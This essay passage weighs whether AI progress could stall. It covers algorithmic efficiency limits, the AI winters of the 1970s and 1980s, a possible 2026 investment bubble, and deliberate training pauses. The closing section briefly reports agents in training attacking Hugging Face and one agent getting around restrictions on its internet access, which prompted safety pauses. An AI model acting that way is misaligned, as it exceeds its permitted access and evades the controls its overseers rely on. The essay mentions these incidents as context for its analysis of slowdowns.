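Even a self-sustaining loop wouldn't show that there is no ceiling. Suppose algorithms can double in efficiency only ten more times before they make the best possible use of existing chips. If each doubling takes 12 months, AI reaches that limit in ten years. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, as in the first case in the table, AI reaches it in about 45 months. Efficiency levels off at about a thousand times today's level either way, but the shrinking doubling times bring the plateau about six years earlier.

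AI that speeds up AI research weakens the argument that data and compute will soon run short. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would more than make up for several years without new chips, and better learning methods might need far less human text. But AI would still need electricity, and companies may well use any efficiency gains to do larger training runs. If AI systems doing research discovered a method that learned well from scarce feedback, AI could improve quickly even at work that is hard to check. But if they only got better at raising scores that a program can measure, AI would reach the ceiling on checkable tasks sooner, while progress on other tasks could be as slow as before.

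## AI winters, and how a funding collapse differs from a technical limit

AI progress could also slow down because people stop paying for it. Popular histories count two AI winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Both times, researchers had run into real technical obstacles and delivered much less than they promised. But particular funders decided to cut the budgets, and some of their reasons had little to do with the technology.

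### The Lighthill report and the cuts of the 1970s

In 1972 Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. The council was the main funder of science at British universities and, according to John McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, wanted help deciding which AI projects to support. Lighthill was new to the subject and agreed only to describe how it looked to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. His report, *Artificial Intelligence*, came out in 1973.

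The main technical obstacle was the *combinatorial explosion*. AI programs of the time solved problems by searching through sequences of actions. With ten possible actions at each step, a three-step plan has 1,000 sequences and a twenty-step plan has 10^20. A program could therefore do well in a small demonstration and fail completely on a real problem. Researchers knew this, but some had made promises that ignored it. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had had the major impact its researchers promised.

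The British government then ended its support for AI at most universities, and large-scale funding returned only in 1983. But the council may have decided to cut funding before Lighthill started. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh.

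The American cuts had a different origin. Most of the money came from ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work not directly related to military needs, because during the Vietnam War many people had come to think the military had too much influence over universities. That decision would have hurt AI laboratories even if their programs had worked perfectly. But at least one cut followed a technical disappointment. In 1974 the agency, by then called DARPA, cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year for a system that understood spoken English only if the words came in a particular order.

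Haigh doubts that these cuts amounted to a winter. The main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest, so it doesn't show that research was going well or that the famous laboratories had enough money. But the field as a whole was growing while its best-known centres lost funding.

### Expert systems, Lisp machines and Strategic Computing

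There is much less doubt about the second winter. In the early 1980s companies rushed to buy *expert systems*, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The first version of the most famous one used 480 rules to turn customers' computer orders into manufacturing plans. DEC, the computer maker that owned it, claimed that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Other companies sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. In 1983 DARPA added a large programme called Strategic Computing, which it promoted to Congress by promising direct military uses.

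All three collapsed within a few years, for different reasons. The table is based mainly on Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

| What collapsed | Promise | Technical obstacle | Why the money stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | A few hundred rules can match a professional's decisions | The rules were brittle and hard to update, and the systems couldn't learn | Most companies couldn't build up the staff to use and maintain them |
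| Lisp machines | AI needs specialised computers | None for AI, since ordinary workstations had caught up | Customers bought the cheaper machines |
| Strategic Computing | Military uses such as self-driving vehicles | Existing methods weren't ready for large-scale use | DARPA's leaders preferred supercomputing, and the government was cutting budgets |

Companies bought expert systems to replace scarce experts, then had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical employees doing this work. The need for so much maintenance was a technical limit of the method. The Lisp machine companies, by contrast, failed because AI programs no longer needed special hardware. An industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared, even though AI research had become cheaper.

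Strategic Computing is harder to classify. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a book about the programme, Gwern judges its results mixed and suggests that many of its goals were premature. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, but related work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon University became an important basis for later self-driving cars. In that case the obstacle was temporary, but DARPA was not willing to wait long enough for it to be overcome.

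Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had described this outcome in 1984 as a worst case. He imagined that the military programme would fail, startups would close, funding would disappear and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the word "AI". Many researchers did rename their projects, and some of the work that led to today's systems continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

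### Did a benchmark bring on the winter?

Quanta Magazine gives another cause. It reports that in 1987 DARPA's first speech-to-text benchmark showed that the best AI could not outperform simple statistical methods. It says this result "helped to usher in an AI winter", and that interest waned and funding dried up for 25 years.

The history that Quanta links to puts these events in a different order. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, write that funding shrank first, after decades of research with little oversight had disappointed its funders. The US government introduced benchmarking during the winter to make progress measurable. McDermott's warning also came three years before the benchmark, and the Lisp machine market collapsed because of cheaper computers. Haigh names speech recognition as a part of DARPA's programme that progressed well.

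The result may still have damaged the reputation of rule-based AI and made its winter worse. But for the field as a whole, benchmarks probably did more to end the winter than to cause it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA's shared tests helped move researchers from rule-based AI to machine learning. The solved benchmarks cited in the no-ceiling argument therefore exist partly because funders had stopped trusting researchers' promises and wanted scores instead.

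### Plateau and winter are separate events

AI can stop improving without losing its funding, and it can lose its funding while it is still improving.

| | No winter | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| No plateau | AI from 2023 to 2026 | Speech recognition after 1987, which kept improving while funding for AI in general shrank |
| Plateau | Imagined: models stop improving in 2028, but customers keep paying for them, much as air travel kept growing after airliners stopped getting faster | Expert systems around 1990, which stayed brittle while their customers left |

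The internet boom of the 1990s also ended in a funding collapse, although the technology kept improving and more people used it every year. The Indian Express' *Could the AI bubble burst?* reports that the Nasdaq share index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and that more than half of the listed dot-com companies had failed by 2004. Someone who predicts a crash in AI shares is therefore not necessarily predicting a limit to AI, and evidence that AI is still improving doesn't show that the shares are safe.

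### Why investors might pull out

According to *AI Investment Bubble* (Som, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before. By November, analysts expected AI infrastructure spending of up to $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to *AI boom může skončit tvrdým pádem*, a Czech news report from Euro.cz. The same report quotes Gary Gensler, who ran the US Securities and Exchange Commission until 2025 and expects the AI bubble to burst and cause a recession before the 2028 presidential election.

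Some of this investment makes sense only if AI keeps improving quickly. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the sums proposed for the coming decade. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sees a "clear possibility that we will hit a wall", an unforeseen difficulty without a quick solution. He thinks this could cause a financial crash, because many of those investing trillions expect progress to continue at roughly its current pace. Landymore reported both views in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, so Bengio's warning came before the large gains of 2026.

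Returns on AI have been modest so far. According to Constantin, the AI100 panel wrote in its November report that "AI is not yet paying its way", since the benefits don't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. In August 2026, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that the share of large firms expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on profits had stayed at 37%. The second figure counts firms, so it would miss growing profits from AI at firms that already had them.

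People also often cite an MIT finding that 95% of AI efforts bring no return, but Som says the figure refers to pilot projects, while The Indian Express says it refers to organisations. The difference matters because a company could fail with nineteen of twenty pilots and still earn a large profit from the last.

Low returns are more dangerous when companies have borrowed the money they invested. Som reports that new debt paid for about 9% of the large cloud companies' investment in 2024 and about 32% by mid-2026. 金融界's *AI热潮正在叠加两类风险，“像互联网泡沫和金融危机生下的孩子”！* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts 2026 borrowing for data centres and other AI investments at more than $410 billion by early September. One developer paid about 7.23% interest on bonds for a data centre linked to Microsoft.

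When a company borrows to fund a project, a delay alone can cause a loss. Suppose it borrows $100 million at 7.23% for a project that will bring in $150 million. If the money arrives after five years, the company owes $142 million and makes a profit of $8 million. If it arrives after seven years, the company owes $163 million and loses $13 million, though the technology works equally well in both cases. Jan Vašík, a Czech fund manager, makes this argument in Euro.cz. He thinks the risk is high, and that it depends on when the revenue arrives rather than on whether AI works.

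Investors can also mistake money that circulates within the industry for demand from outside. Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while OpenAI agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia invests $10 billion and OpenAI spends it on those chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has yet paid for anything the chips do. Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash and is now betting against Nvidia, claims that suppliers fund almost all of Nvidia's customers. Gensler is more moderate in Cekin.si's *Balon bi lahko počil, sledila bi recesija*, where he says that such deals make it harder to tell how much the sector owes.

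Opposition to data centres adds to the risk. When voters block a site, as they did in almost every ballot measure of November 2026, a company may have nowhere to run chips it has paid for.

None of this shows when a crash might come. The economist Steve Keen expects the boom to last less than a year, but he relies on his own estimate that lasting customers bring in only a fifth of what the industry spends, and 金融界 notes that outsiders can't verify it. *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a report that calls the bubble "unique in recent history in its size, scope, and risk". In late November, *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) described research by economists in London and Cambridge who looked for signs of speculation in 170 years of financial journalism. The 97% is the top of a range of estimates of the chance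 that AI shares were in a bubble in September, not the chance that AI will stop improving.

### Why a winter may not come

The best evidence against a winter is that customers are paying, although the newest revenue figures rest on unnamed sources. Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026), but reports six weeks earlier had put it at just over $40 billion, so the newer figure needs confirmation. Both companies' figures project recent sales over a whole year.

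If both are right, the two companies had sales running at about $135 billion a year, nearly four times Som's upper estimate of $35 billion for what the leading AI developers were likely to earn together. That is less than a fifth of the $725 billion that the four largest investors planned to spend. But those investors also rent computing power to other customers and use it for search and advertising, and most of what they build will last longer than a year.

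Stanford HAI reports that AI reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet, with generative AI adoption at nearly 53%. The analyst Benedict Evans told The Guardian that one doesn't have to believe in AGI to expect large changes in advertising, search and software. He compared AI investment with the roughly $600 billion a year that the oil and gas industry spends, and called it "not an impossible amount of money". By 2026, four technology companies alone planned to spend more than that, which makes his comparison less reassuring.

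Today's AI investors are also stronger than those of the 1990s. Vašík points out that many dot-com companies had hardly any revenue, while the biggest investors in AI have profits and cash. Even Gensler expects the largest technology companies to survive. He thinks the first to fail would be the "neoclouds", smaller and heavily indebted companies that rent out AI chips.

Bengio considers a stall in AI progress unlikely. Continued progress would make a funding crash less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because investors who have borrowed heavily need AI to earn money on schedule. Progress could slow to half its present speed without reaching a technical limit, and that could still be too slow for those investors to repay their lenders on time.

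AI has far more paying customers now than it did in the 1980s, so a winter as deep as the last one looks unlikely. Haigh explains that early AI was vulnerable because it depended on a few funders and expensive computers and had little to sell. AI companies now have plenty to sell, but they still need very expensive computers, and a few companies and lenders pay for most of those computers. A sharp fall in investment is therefore much easier to imagine than a general loss of interest in AI.

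### How a winter could cause a plateau

Such a fall could stop progress even if researchers hadn't reached a technical limit. Suppose that after a crash companies cut the compute for their largest training runs to a quarter within a year, and that with fewer experiments, algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold. The effective compute of the largest new run would fall to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 of its earlier level, and at 1.5-fold growth it would need another 2.4 years to recover. For more than three years, nobody could train a model with more effective compute than the best existing one.

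A funding collapse would look like a technical limit on a chart of capability. But existing models would still work and might become cheaper to use, and progress would resume once companies could pay for larger training runs again.

Infrastructure built during a bubble can remain useful after the crash. About 90% of the railway lines that British investors paid for during the bubble of the 1840s became a lasting part of the network. After the dot-com crash, a surplus of fibre-optic cable made internet access cheaper. If neoclouds went bankrupt, researchers might rent their chips at very low prices and so lose less compute. But Keen estimates that AI chips stop being competitive after three or four years, while railway lines last for decades. Cheap chips could help researchers through a short winter, but a long one would leave them with outdated hardware unless someone paid for new chips.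 The data centres' buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips.

### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies can also slow down by choice, and in 2026 some did. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

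Short pauses hardly show in the data. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week delay lowers the best model's horizon by about 8%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. A six-month pause would leave it at about a third of its expected length, and many people would take that for a plateau. Charts of released models can also show a slowdown when only the releases have stopped. METR found a speed-up at Anthropic despite the summer's pauses, and it showed partly in unreleased models.

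A flat line on such a chart can therefore have at least three causes, which outsiders could tell apart only if they knew how much compute companies were using and what they gained from it:

| Cause | Compute used for training | Gain from a given increase in compute | What would end the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | Keeps growing at first | Shrinks | A better method |
| Winter | Falls after investment falls | Stays about the same | New money |
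| Safety pause | Falls although the company could afford more | Stays about the same | A decision to resume |

Companies publish little of this information. A company running out of money could describe its cuts as a safety measure, and one whose new model had disappointed could say it was holding the model back out of caution. One cause can also lead to another. A long pause for safety could bring on a winter, because it would delay the revenue that lenders are counting on.
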